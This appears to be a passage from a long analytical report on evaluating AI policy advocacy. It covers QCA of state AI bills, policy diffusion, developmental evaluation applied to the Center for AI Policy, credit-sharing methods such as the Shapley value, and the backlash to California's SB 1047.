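Depending on which defensible change we make to the scoring, endorsement either drops out of the result or is the only condition left in it. A company or a governor seeking credit for state AI laws could therefore choose the scoring that suited them.

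Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013), tested this kind of fragility on a published analysis of why some of 16 rich countries had generous welfare states. Reversing one country's outcome at a time changed the solution in 4 of 16 runs, and leaving out one country at a time changed it in 2 of 16. Reversing the outcomes of the nine bills one at a time changes the parsimonious solution in 4 of 9 runs. The four sensitive bills are the ones that have a truth table row to themselves, so no other bill in the row can offset a mistake.

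Adding conditions makes this worse. Suppose we add a fourth, whether one party held both the governorship and the legislature. The truth table grows from 8 rows to 16, but the bills fill only six, so the number of empty rows rises from three to ten. The new condition separates Virginia, where a Republican governor faced a Democratic legislature, from the other bills in its row. But SB 1047 and the Colorado, Texas and Connecticut bills still share a row, although two were signed and two were not. One-party control now appears in both recipes of the complex solution, only because every signed bill in the table had it.

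Even a stable result would not show the direction of causation. Governors probably spend more time rewriting bills they expect to sign, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the last round of cuts. Both conditions may partly be signs that a bill was already likely to succeed.

### When "adopted" means different things

National laws are harder to compare than state bills because the outcome itself varies.

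| Place | What happened | Passed a general AI law | Duties backed by fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act passed in 2024; some duties later postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act passed in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Canada | Bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025 | No | No |
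| United Kingdom | Government promised binding rules, which had not arrived by late 2026 | No | No |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024, which then stalled in the lower house | No | No |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a bill is more likely to be adopted when one of its main aims is to promote the country's AI industry, as in South Korea and Japan. This condition has a consistency of 1 if any general AI law counts as adoption, but only 0.5 if the law must include fines, because Japan then counts as a failure.

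Scoring by degree can help. The researcher might give the EU 1, South Korea 0.8 and Japan 0.3, but would have to publish the rule behind those numbers before looking at the results. The cases scored zero also differ. Canada's bill died along with everything else before Parliament when the prime minister announced his resignation, whereas the British government never introduced one. With only six cases, even three conditions would leave at least two of the eight rows empty.

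### Bills that copy each other

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across hundreds of societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some societies might have borrowed their customs from others, in which case they were not separate pieces of evidence. Researchers call this Galton's problem.

AI bills are far from independent of one another. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, and New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act based on SB 53. Colorado's bill drew on Connecticut's, and legislators from several states, including Virginia, exchanged ideas in a working group. The nine bills may therefore amount to only about four independent families.

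Suppose developers endorse bills in five states and all five governors sign. If each governor had a 50% chance of signing anyway and decided independently, the chance of all five signing would be about 3%. If four of them followed the first, the chance would be 50%, and the five signatures would be very weak evidence that endorsements matter.

Researchers can measure some of this copying from the bills' texts. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, compared each of 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills. Model bills are templates that an organisation writes for legislators to adapt. The report counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a template's sentences.

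| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, were highly similar to any of the templates. This is a low estimate of copying in general, because the researchers searched for only three sources and a legislator can borrow an idea without its wording. For instance, they left Connecticut's SB 2 out of the Workday count, although journalists had earlier listed it among the bills resembling Workday's.

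Other text comparisons also find little copying between states. Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covered more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 and found limited reuse across states and sessions. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own bills or filing duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on a similar collection, reports that most of the text states copy from each other is definitions.

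Galton's problem is probably mild for the average AI bill but severe for the famous ones, which evaluators are most likely to study. There are few frontier AI bills, and their sponsors and opponents follow each other closely. An evaluator can record which earlier bill each bill's text came from, then repeat the analysis with only one bill from each family to see whether the result holds.

Copying can also be an outcome a campaign wants. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in bills resembling Workday's, from five to one. The timing is consistent with this, but the numbers are small and the 2025 count covers less than four months. Legislators may also have lost interest in an ageing template.

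### What diffusion studies have found

Political scientists often study the spread of laws with event-history analysis, which estimates how a state's traits affect its chance of adopting a policy in a given year. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. In the paper's main model, a state leaves the data once it has passed its first AI law.

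States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. States with large economies or full Democratic control may also have been more likely to adopt them, but the evidence for this was weaker. The inflation finding deserves caution because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Other nationwide changes at the same time, such as the pandemic, could produce a similar pattern.

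A neighbouring state's adoption made no significant difference. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), which modelled how policies spread between pairs of states, also found that adoption depended on economic capacity and professional institutions, not on how close the states were. Neither result rules out copying, because states can copy distant ones, as New York's governor did when she took her text from the other side of the country.

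Kim found that bills in states with larger economies were less likely to pass. This seems to contradict Parinandi and colleagues, but they studied whether a state adopted any AI law, while Kim studied whether a particular bill passed. A large state can introduce many bills, pass some and still reject most of them. Kim also found that bills were more likely to pass when their sponsors were aligned with both the legislature and the governor, and when they had more co-sponsors. Campaigners often recruit co-sponsors, but legislators also like to join bills that already look likely to pass.

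The results of all these studies depend on when the researchers stop counting. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) point out in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that many diffusion studies are snapshots of a policy's spread. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 AI measures introduced in 2025, of which 22 had passed by 27 June. A study that ended on that date would have missed the signing of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

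### A published QCA of state AI bills

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used QCA to study the status of 386 bills as of October 2025. Its six conditions were a state's income, success in reducing poverty, skilled workforce, business environment, governor's party and voting habits. So few bills had passed or failed that the researchers instead looked for combinations of conditions associated with bills not passing, not failing, or remaining active.

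They found four routes to bills not passing: a weak business environment, a less skilled workforce, high income in a Democratic-leaning state, and a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state. To explain the third, they speculated that powerful tech companies persuade legislators to slow bills down. They didn't measure lobbying, so an evaluator can't cite the study as evidence that lobbying worked.

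Some of the results are hard to reconcile. A less skilled workforce appears among the routes to not passing and among the routes to not failing, which suggests that bills in those states stay active. But neither of the two routes to active bills includes a less skilled workforce, and one requires a highly skilled workforce. The published article gives no consistency scores, which might show which of these patterns is weakest. Six conditions also produce 64 possible combinations, so with 50 states, at least 14 combinations have no state in them.

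In QCA, the causes of failure are not simply the reverse of the causes of success, so we can't infer what gets bills passed from what goes with bills not passing. The researchers' method therefore doesn't support their conclusion that there are clear pathways to passing a bill.

An earlier study by the same team, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), examined which states introduce many AI bills. It found two routes to a high number of bills. One combines a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and the other combines high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fit both. These findings could help a funder anticipate where there will be activity, but a campaign can't change the age or income of a state's population. To evaluate campaigns, researchers would need to score individual bills, including whether a campaign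 was present and what it did.

### Critics and defenders

Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, used computer simulations to test whether QCA could recover causes built into the data. QCA often needed large datasets to find even a simple causal model. But large datasets tend to contain more errors, and QCA can be highly sensitive to errors. Adding hundreds of hastily scored AI bills to the nine above would therefore not be an easy fix.

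The sociologists Samuel Lucas and Alisa Szatrowski went further and said that QCA identifies "asymmetric causal illusions", but Rohlfing refers to a "notorious mistake" in their first simulation. *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014) replied that Lucas and Szatrowski had misunderstood the method and had a different philosophy of science. It defended QCA as a way to discover alternative routes to one outcome.

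Rubinson and Ragin now call QCA a descriptive technique. They write that it can't establish causes or separate the effect of one condition from the rest of its combination, and that researchers have to look for causes within individual cases. This answers the charge that QCA produces false causes, but it also gives up the claim that funders would most like to make. An evaluator who followed their advice could not use the nine bills to estimate the effect of an endorsement.

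The table can still help the evaluator choose which cases to investigate. Colorado and Virginia had similar bills with identical scores, but Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's bill and Virginia's governor vetoed his. Party control is an obvious explanation but an incomplete one, because Polis, a Democrat, signed despite serious reservations. The evaluator could start process tracing by interviewing the aides who advised each governor and looking for any drafts of a veto message for Polis.

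## The Center for AI Policy: judging a strategy that has to change

The methods covered so far mostly work back from a past decision. They are less useful for a campaign that is still choosing what to do, or one that closes before a decision is made. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent two years urging the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation, and changed its aims and its model bill in that time. It ran out of money in 2025 without getting a law passed.

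Developmental evaluation is done alongside a changing strategy to inform its changes, so it suits campaigns like this one. CAIP does not appear to have used it, so the analysis below applies it in hindsight, as an illustration.

### Evaluating a moving strategy

Patton's *Developmental Evaluation* (2010) traces the method to his five-year contract with a community leadership programme. He was to spend the first half suggesting improvements (formative evaluation) and the second half judging whether the programme worked (summative evaluation). The plan depended on the programme settling into a fixed form halfway through, but the client wanted to keep changing it.

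| Kind of evaluation | Question for a lobbying group | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Formative | How could our briefings for congressional staff be better? | The group will go on giving briefings |
| Summative | Did the briefings change any bill? | The briefings are settled enough to judge |
| Developmental | Congress has changed hands. Should we still give briefings, and for which bill? | The goal and the methods may both change |

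Patton's Nonprofit Quarterly article, *Evaluation for the Way We Work*, adds that a change isn't necessarily an improvement. People often do something different because their circumstances have changed. A group that softens its bill after an election may be adapting sensibly, but it hasn't made progress.

The evaluator works closely with the team for a long time. USAID's *Analysis Across Pilots Report*, from the US government's former aid agency, recommends embedding the evaluator fully in the team while strengthening the evaluator's independence. These aims are in tension. Patton's eight principles for the method include rigour and timely feedback, but USAID (2023) found that practice varied considerably.

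At a lobbying group, the evaluator might sit in on weekly planning meetings, read notes from meetings with congressional staff, and phone a few of those staff to ask what they remember. Before the next planning meeting, the evaluator would write a page on what the team had expected, what happened, and what might explain the gap. Every few months, the team would use these pages to revise its theory of change. USAID's *Developmental Evaluation in Practice* advises agreeing at the start on what the evaluation will and will not cover.

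This work produces dated versions of the theory of change, the evaluator's notes, a list of predictions and a log of decisions. These records help anyone who later tries process tracing, because the team wrote them before it knew the result.

### CAIP's record, by its own account

In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy announced that it would write legislative text and promote it to Congress immediately, while many other groups were building influence to use later. The center proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and have emergency powers to shut down development. It wanted both to "pass meaningful legislation this policy window" and to build a coalition for the future. That October its director wrote to a federal advisory committee that he hoped for appropriate action "in the coming months" (Larsen, 2023).

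By May 2025 the aim had changed. Green-Lowe (2025), by then CAIP's executive director, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that CAIP was not trying to get its bill passed at any particular time. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to find the proposals familiar and serious, so that legislators would turn to them once a mass movement or an AI disaster had made them ready to act.

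His post was a funding appeal, so its list of achievements comes from someone with a strong interest in making them look good.

| Claim in the appeal | What it would show | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 406 meetings with congressional offices | Access | Only with CAIP's records |
| Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills | Influence on wording | No, because CAIP kept the offices' names private |
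| Three sponsors' press releases quoted CAIP's endorsement | Sponsors thought its support was useful | Yes |
| Representative Tom Kean Jr.'s letter to AI chief executives echoed CAIP's survey of candidates | Influence on one member's questions | Yes, by comparing the two texts |

The accepted edits are the best evidence of influence, but also the hardest to check. None of the three bills passed. An outsider who promised confidentiality could compare CAIP's emails with dated drafts to establish whether the offices used its wording. The Kean letter is weaker evidence because CAIP had endorsed Kean after he pledged to promote AI safety, so he might have asked similar questions anyway.

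Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Even if all 406 meetings took place in its second year, CAIP averaged only about 100 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. The claim can be true only if the people responsible for AI policy number fewer than about 200.

### What the funders' refusals show

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025, according to Green-Lowe, eight funders and individual donors turned CAIP down without any specific criticism. Readers of the appeal gave some money, including donations of $10,000 and $30,000, but not enough to keep CAIP open.

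One commenter on *Please Donate to CAIP* warned that a group every major funder has declined is probably worse than it looks, because funders often know things they won't say in public. The commenter would generally give in such cases only if they understood the situation well, saw little risk of doing harm, and either had a reason to disagree with the funders or thought poorly of their judgement. The donor who gave $10,000 guessed that institutions were too timid about politics, but accepted that CAIP might have a flaw outsiders could not see.

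The refusals are evidence against CAIP, but they probably amount to fewer than eight separate opinions. Some funders told CAIP that third parties had said it was not a good use of money. If several of these funders asked the same few people in Washington, they were repeating one judgement. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, was on Green-Lowe's list, but its representative replied that it had not spoken with CAIP before.

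Funders can also decline for reasons unrelated to quality. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, told CAIP that money for lobbying groups was scarce partly because of how the tax system treats them. But it also expressed doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and said its lobbying record was better than expected, though not strong enough. This criticism is vague, but it is more substantial than the appeal suggested.

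### Four explanations for winning no law

The absence of a law is very weak evidence of how well CAIP worked. Suppose a well-run campaign for a strong federal law has a 4% chance of success in two years and a badly run one has a 1% chance. The well-run campaign would fail 96% of the time and the badly run one 99%, so an evaluator who began by giving CAIP a 50% chance of being well run should lower that only to 49% when no law passes.

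Smaller results are more informative. If a well-run group has a 60% chance of getting three offices to accept its edits in that time, and a badly run group has a 20% chance, confirming that three offices accepted CAIP's edits would raise the probability that CAIP was well run from 50% to 75%.

To learn why CAIP won no law, an evaluator would need evidence that differs between the possible explanations.

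| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The theory of change was wrong | Staff who knew CAIP's proposals well still ignored them when they had a chance to act | Interviews with the drafters of later federal AI bills |
| The execution was weak | Similar groups got more out of the same Congress | Staffers' ratings of several groups, with an invented one included |
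| The money was too short | Results improved as the team grew and stopped when it shrank | Results and staff numbers for each quarter |
| The period was hopeless | Much easier bills failed too | The fate of modest AI bills with wide support |

The public evidence best supports the view that the period was hopeless, at least until January 2025. Green-Lowe described the Congress that ended that month as historically unproductive. He had a reason to blame Congress, but his examples are easy to check. Bills to fund voluntary AI standards and a public computing resource had broad support but did not pass. Neither did the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million to help sellers of synthetic DNA vet their customers. A Congress that would not pass these bills was very unlikely to let a new federal office block the release of AI models.

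A hopeless political period is a poor excuse for a campaign's lack of results if the campaigners should have foreseen it. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that the policy window had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions, and that pushing early for binding rules had led their opponents to organise and damaged the advocates' credibility. In Leicht's view, committing everything to that window made sense for advocates who thought it was their only chance, but not for those who wanted a strong position when the next one opened. CAIP had announced both aims in 2023, and by Leicht's argument they conflict. He doesn't discuss CAIP, so an evaluator would need to ask congressional staff whether its early warnings had made them more or less willing to listen later.

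CAIP closed for lack of money, but that can't explain much of what happened before 2025, since in 2024 CAIP found it harder to hire people than to raise money for their salaries. Still, its budget may have been far too small from the beginning. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, fifteen times what CAIP needed for a year. If that is the relevant comparison, another few hundred thousand dollars would have kept CAIP open without making a law much more likely.

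There are signs of weak execution. CAIP started with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of the original team left soon after it made its first professional hires. It did not reach ten staff until January 2025. A former staff member later wrote that CAIP had probably hired too quickly and put people in roles that did not suit them, and said of its impact, "we don't really know". These admissions are credible because they went against the writer's interest. But a badly organised group can still do as well as anyone could in a Congress that passes very few laws, so comparing CAIP with similar groups matters more than the admissions.

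The theory of change is the hardest of the four to judge because CAIP had two. The 2023 theory was wrong about timing, since no law passed in that policy window. CAIP closed before anyone could properly test its 2025 theory that Congress would turn to well-prepared proposals in a crisis.

An evaluator could now partly test the theory by comparing the House's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with CAIP's model bill and asking the drafters whether they had used it. Borrowed wording would be good evidence for the theory, but finding none would count only slightly against it, because the plan also relied on advocates being there to help, and CAIP had closed by then.

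### Two decisions, reconstructed

A developmental evaluator would have been most useful before the results were known. CAIP faced one important decision in the autumn of 2024, when it was still hiring, and another that winter, when Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress. The predictions and advice below are invented.

| | Filling the last posts, autumn 2024 | Rewriting the model bill, winter 2024–25 |
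|---|---|---|
| Question to ask | What does each donor need to see before giving again? | Do Republican staff object to a new agency, to any binding duty, or to a subject they associate with Biden? |
| Prediction to write down | By 31 January, donors will have promised $800,000 in writing, half of next year's costs: 70% | By 30 June, two Republican offices will send detailed comments on the new text: 50% |
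| Advice | Leave two posts empty until the promises arrive | Show ten Republican staffers one-page outlines of the old and new versions before rewriting anything |
| If the prediction fails | Cut the plan for 2025 to fit the money promised | Stop revising the text and find out what else is in the way |

The hiring decision was worth questioning at the time, though knowing that the money later ran out makes caution look obviously right. Funding that arrives after a half-hour call can stop just as quickly, and CAIP had no director of fundraising until October 2024. Green-Lowe later wrote that he never knew what results donors expected, and that he might have turned down the job if he had known.

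Waiting would have been risky too. CAIP had tried doing without some roles, and congressional offices then asked pointed questions about whom it represented. The evaluator's job would have been to present both risks to the team and let it decide.

CAIP published its revised bill in April 2025, five months after the election. To appeal to Republicans, the new version relied more on private auditors and less on government administration. That was a sensible response if Republican staff disliked the old bill because of its bureaucracy. But Green-Lowe's impression in 2025 was that the staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. If he was right, the bill's timing mattered more than its content, and CAIP gained little from its concessions.

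The evaluator would also have recorded how much safety the rewrite gave up. Without that record, a team can easily remember each compromise as an advance. There is no public evidence of how Republican offices received the new bill, and a month later CAIP was appealing for its own survival.

### A goal that can never be missed

The main objection to developmental evaluation is that a group can avoid ever failing by revising its goal after each setback. CAIP failed to achieve its 2023 aim, but under its 2025 aim it could have gone any number of years without a law and still not have counted as failing.

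The change may have been right, since advocates can't control when Congress acts. But outsiders can't tell whether CAIP had learned something or was making excuses. Larsen left in the spring of 2024, partly because he had found political change harder than he expected, according to Green-Lowe. A note written at the time, explaining what CAIP now believed and why, would be better evidence than an explanation in a funding appeal a year later.

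A log of strategy changes provides such notes. Each entry should give a verdict on the old goal before it introduces the new one. An imaginary entry for CAIP might read:

- **Date:** 10 January 2025.
- **Old goal:** Congress passes binding duties for frontier developers by the end of 2024.
- **Verdict:** Missed. In August 2023 we gave it a 15% chance.
- **New goal:** By the end of 2025, half of the 20 most important committee staff can describe our bill without prompting.
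- **Reason:** Even AI bills with wide support did not pass.
- **We will have been wrong if:** Congress passes a serious AI law in 2025 and nobody consults us.

Recording dated predictions makes it harder for a group to explain away its failures one at a time. Suppose a group gives each of five results a 70% chance, and only one happens. If the forecasts were sound and the results independent, the chance of one or none happening would be about 3%. The group was probably too optimistic, even if it has a good excuse for each miss.

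Groups also need to decide in advance when they would close or drop a strategy. Stopping if no law has passed after two years would be a bad rule, because it would end 96% of the well-run campaigns in the earlier example. A better rule would use signs of progress that should appear even when Congress passes few laws. For example, CAIP might have agreed to stop if, after eighteen months, fewer than five of those 20 staff could describe its bill and no office had asked for its advice in the previous six months.

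The staff should not apply the rule, since their jobs depend on it. A board or funder could apply it, and could overrule it if they wrote down why. Even a good rule will sometimes lead a group to close shortly before the crisis it was preparing for. A group that expects this should tell donors at the start how many years of waiting it is asking them to fund.

These safeguards fit awkwardly with the method's purpose, which Patton describes as learning rather than accountability to outsiders. Staff who know that a funder will read the log may write it to please the funder. *Evaluating Social Innovation*, a paper by the consultancy FSG that drew on interviews with 19 funders, goes further and calls formative and summative evaluation "no match" for innovative programmes. That seems too strong, because a donor deciding whether to give a group another $1.6 million needs a verdict, even if the group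 would rather keep developing.

As a compromise, the group could keep the evaluator's candid notes private and give funders only the predictions, results and log entries. Someone other than the evaluator should score the predictions, because an evaluator who helped choose a strategy has a stake in its success. That scorer could also check confidential claims, such as CAIP's three accepted edits, without publishing the offices' names.

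No AI policy group or funder appears to have publicly reported using developmental evaluation, though some may use it privately. Outside AI policy, Canada's McConnell Foundation published an introduction to the method in 2008 and has since adopted it in its own work, according to the foundation's *A Developmental Evaluation Companion*.

Some AI funders already use parts of the method. Longview Philanthropy, one of those that declined to fund CAIP, says it attaches quantitative predictions to the grants it recommends. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the series that began with his appeal, Green-Lowe complained that AI safety funders evaluate grants too informally. He was not neutral, but funders could answer him by publishing their predictions for a few old advocacy grants alongside the results.

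## What a finding of influence tells a funder

Suppose an evaluator finds good evidence that a group helped pass a state AI law, and the group asks its funder for another $2 million. The funder still needs to know how much the group raised the law's chance of passing, what the law does once in force, and whether one success predicts another.

A finding of influence doesn't show how much a group raised a bill's chance of passing, because a rise from 90% to 92% may leave much the same evidence as a rise from 30% to 60%.

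The law may also do less than the funder paid for. Anyone who funded the campaign for New York's RAISE Act paid for a ban on releasing dangerous models, which the governor's rewrite removed. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the rewrite also exempted catastrophes caused by "lawful activity of the federal government" from the usual reporting and liability rules.

Past success is a weaker guide than it seems, because some groups succeed by luck. Suppose a funder supports 100 groups. Twenty are skilled and have a 30% chance of helping to pass a law in any two-year period, while the other 80 are ordinary and have a 10% chance. On average, 14 will succeed, six skilled and eight ordinary, so a group that has just succeeded is more likely to be ordinary than skilled. Its chance of succeeding again in the next two years is about 19%, compared with 14% for a group picked at random.

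### The cost of a percentage point

Suppose the group spent $2 million and raised the law's chance of passing by five percentage points, at $400,000 per point. The figures here and below are invented. The campaign could have cost from $1.6 million to $2.5 million, depending on how much of the group's rent and salaries went to it, and the increase could have been from 2 to 12.5 points. The law might deliver 50% of the benefit its supporters expected, with a range of 25% to 100%. The next campaign might be 50% as effective as the last, with the same range.

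cost per point = spending ÷ (points × share of benefit delivered × share of effectiveness that carries over)

| What the funder takes into account | Middle estimate | Every input at its best or worst | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and chance of passage | $400,000 | $128,000 to $1.25 million | $160,000 to $1.0 million |
| Also what the law does once in force | $800,000 | $128,000 to $5 million | $250,000 to $2.6 million |
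| Also whether success carries over | $1.6 million | $128,000 to $20 million | $410,000 to $6.2 million |

The last column assumes that each input has a 90% chance of falling within its range, that the inputs are independent, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the funder would pay $100 million for a certain and fully effective law, one point is worth $1 million. In the first row, almost the whole range looks like a bargain at that price. In the last row, the grant is probably a bad buy, though it could still be a very good one. The claim that ControlAI is highly cost-effective was made without any of these steps.

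The inputs probably aren't independent. A bill is easier to pass after its sponsors have weakened it, so a large rise in the chance of passage may come with a small benefit. That would narrow the range somewhat, but the campaigns that spent the least per percentage point of added chance may also be the ones that conceded the most.

The formula also fails if the group may have had no effect, because the funder might have to divide by zero. Expected points per $1 million is a safer measure. If there is a 50% chance that the group added ten points and a 50% chance that it added none, $2 million bought five points on average, or 2.5 per $1 million.

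### Dividing the credit

Other groups usually worked for the same law, and each may claim credit for the same increase in its chance of passing. Suppose one group drafts a bill, another lobbies legislators and a third organises voters. The chances below are invented.

| Groups that campaign | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Drafters | 20% |
| Lobbyists | 20% |
| Organisers | 10% |
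| Drafters and lobbyists | 50% |
| Drafters and organisers | 30% |
| Lobbyists and organisers | 30% |
| All three | 70% |

Together the groups raise the chance from 10% to 70%, or by 60 percentage points. Without the drafters it would fall to 30%, so their counterfactual credit is 40 points. The lobbyists also get 40 and the organisers 20, which makes 100 points of credit for a 60-point effect. The total is too high because the groups depend on each other. A good draft helps more when someone is lobbying for it, and this method credits both groups with that extra benefit.

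When groups can replace each other, the total is too low, as in the hypothetical legislature where three redundant groups got no credit.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides credit for a campaign's effect among the groups involved so that their shares always add up to the whole. To calculate it, the evaluator imagines the groups joining the campaign one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each group adds when it joins.

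| Order of joining | Drafters add | Lobbyists add | Organisers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters, lobbyists, organisers | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Drafters, organisers, lobbyists | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Lobbyists, drafters, organisers | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Lobbyists, organisers, drafters | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Organisers, drafters, lobbyists | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Organisers, lobbyists, drafters | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **25** | **25** | **10** |

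The formula also treats identical contributors alike and gives nothing to a group that never adds anything.

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. Suppose twenty donors can each fund a separate project worth 10 units, or all join one project worth 100 that fails if anyone drops out. Donors who think counterfactually each credit themselves with the full 100 and join, so together they produce 100 units when they could have produced 200. The Shapley value of joining is 5 units per donor, so donors who use it choose the separate projects.

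The donors could also solve that problem by talking to each other and comparing the totals. For a funder deciding alone, the Shapley value can give the wrong answer. Suppose other funders have already paid the drafters and the lobbyists. Paying the organisers would add 20 points, but their Shapley value is 10, so a funder relying on it would choose a rival project that adds 15. Defenders of the formula can reply that it should treat payments already made as fixed, but the organisers' value is then 20, the same as the counterfactual. If the other funders haven't committed yet, the funder needs to predict how they will react, and the formula doesn't help with that.

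The results also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the evaluator includes the senator who sponsored the bill, without whom there would be no bill, the drafters and lobbyists each fall from 25 points to 15 and the organisers from 10 to about 7, though none of them did anything differently. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity reminds people in India to get vaccinated. Its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 when the government counts as ten agencies instead of one.

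Finally, the evaluator has to estimate the chance of passage for every combination of groups, though only one combination ever happened. That takes eight estimates for three groups and 1,024 for ten. Funders can reasonably use the Shapley value to stop several grantees from each claiming full credit for the same success, but it is a poor way to choose the next grant.

### Judging the advocates

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that funders should mostly stop evaluating single campaigns. They compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, plenty of money and broad coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might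 have been mainly luck, in which case a funder who copied the health campaign's tactics would have learned nothing useful. Opponents also adapt, and tactics such as flooding Congress with phone calls stopped working once everyone used them.

Teles and Schmitt proposed that funders support many groups and strategies, accept a lot of failures, and judge the return on the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. That period should include what happens after a law passes, since some reforms last and others, like the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, are gradually undone. They also wanted funders to evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy, by asking whether an organisation adapts well and develops talented people, and whether others in its field listen to it.

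It helps to look at advocates over time, because repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single success. In the example of the 100 groups, 43% of those that succeed once are skilled, compared with 69% of those that succeed twice in a row. The case for judging funders by their portfolios is weaker. Suppose an average funder's grants each have a 10% chance of success and a skilled funder's have a 20% chance. Out of 20 grants, the average funder will still get four or more successes 13% of the time, and the skilled one will get three or fewer 41% of the time. These figures assume that grants succeed or fail independently, but many AI policy grants depend on the same Congress and the same few governors.

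Teles and Schmitt suggest mapping which groups are central to a policy network. The strongest objection is that this approach rewards reputation and access. By that measure, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would be one of the best advocates in AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider. The firm may well have changed their minds, but they may also call it because it is rich or they already agree with it.

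A funder who relied on such connections would also tend to overlook newcomers. Teles and Schmitt note that the campaign group MoveOn faced years of scepticism because its methods were unfamiliar. They admit that competitors may judge a group too harshly and friends too kindly. Some funders who turned down the Center for AI Policy had relied on this kind of hearsay.

Three staff members of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education campaigns, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can judge advocacy on evidence that anyone can verify. They rejected the idea that evaluation is a craft. The foundation's grantees have to state who will achieve what, how much, by when, and how anyone will know. When the US education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited a grantee's report on teacher evaluation in a speech, the foundation took this as clear evidence of impact. The citation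 is easy to verify but is weak evidence of influence, since Duncan may have cited the report because he already agreed with it.

Still, the foundation is right to ask for specific statements in advance. Teles told the consultancy Firetail, for *A shield not a sword*, that he worried about measures turning into audits once donors start looking at them. A funder could avoid this by scoring its own staff's forecasts. A grant officer with good political judgement should be better at predicting which groups will win amendments or gain sponsors, and a well-connected officer with poor judgement would be easier to spot.

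### Did the SB 1047 fight create its own opposition?

A cost per point leaves out any harm the campaign does. Teles and Schmitt warn that an early success can mobilise opponents. If a campaign adds five points to one bill's chance of passing but takes two points from each of three later bills of equal value, the net effect is a loss of one point.

The best-known claim of this kind in AI policy concerns SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht argued that opponents had not been organised before the bill and would be ready for the next one. He said this did not prove that the campaign had been a mistake. He later suggested that advocates should have focused first on government AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance than binding rules.

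Some evidence supports him. A vice president of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Pluribus News reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally, and that the fight began a new phase of tech lobbying in Sacramento. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that the firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed the lobbying against New York's RAISE Act the next year.

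But SB 1047 can't explain why Andreessen Horowitz entered politics. In December 2023, about two months before Senator Wiener introduced the bill, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would do so "for the first time". In a later article, the firm wrote that it had built its political programme because of well-funded advocacy groups. That fits a backlash against advocacy in general better than a backlash against one bill.

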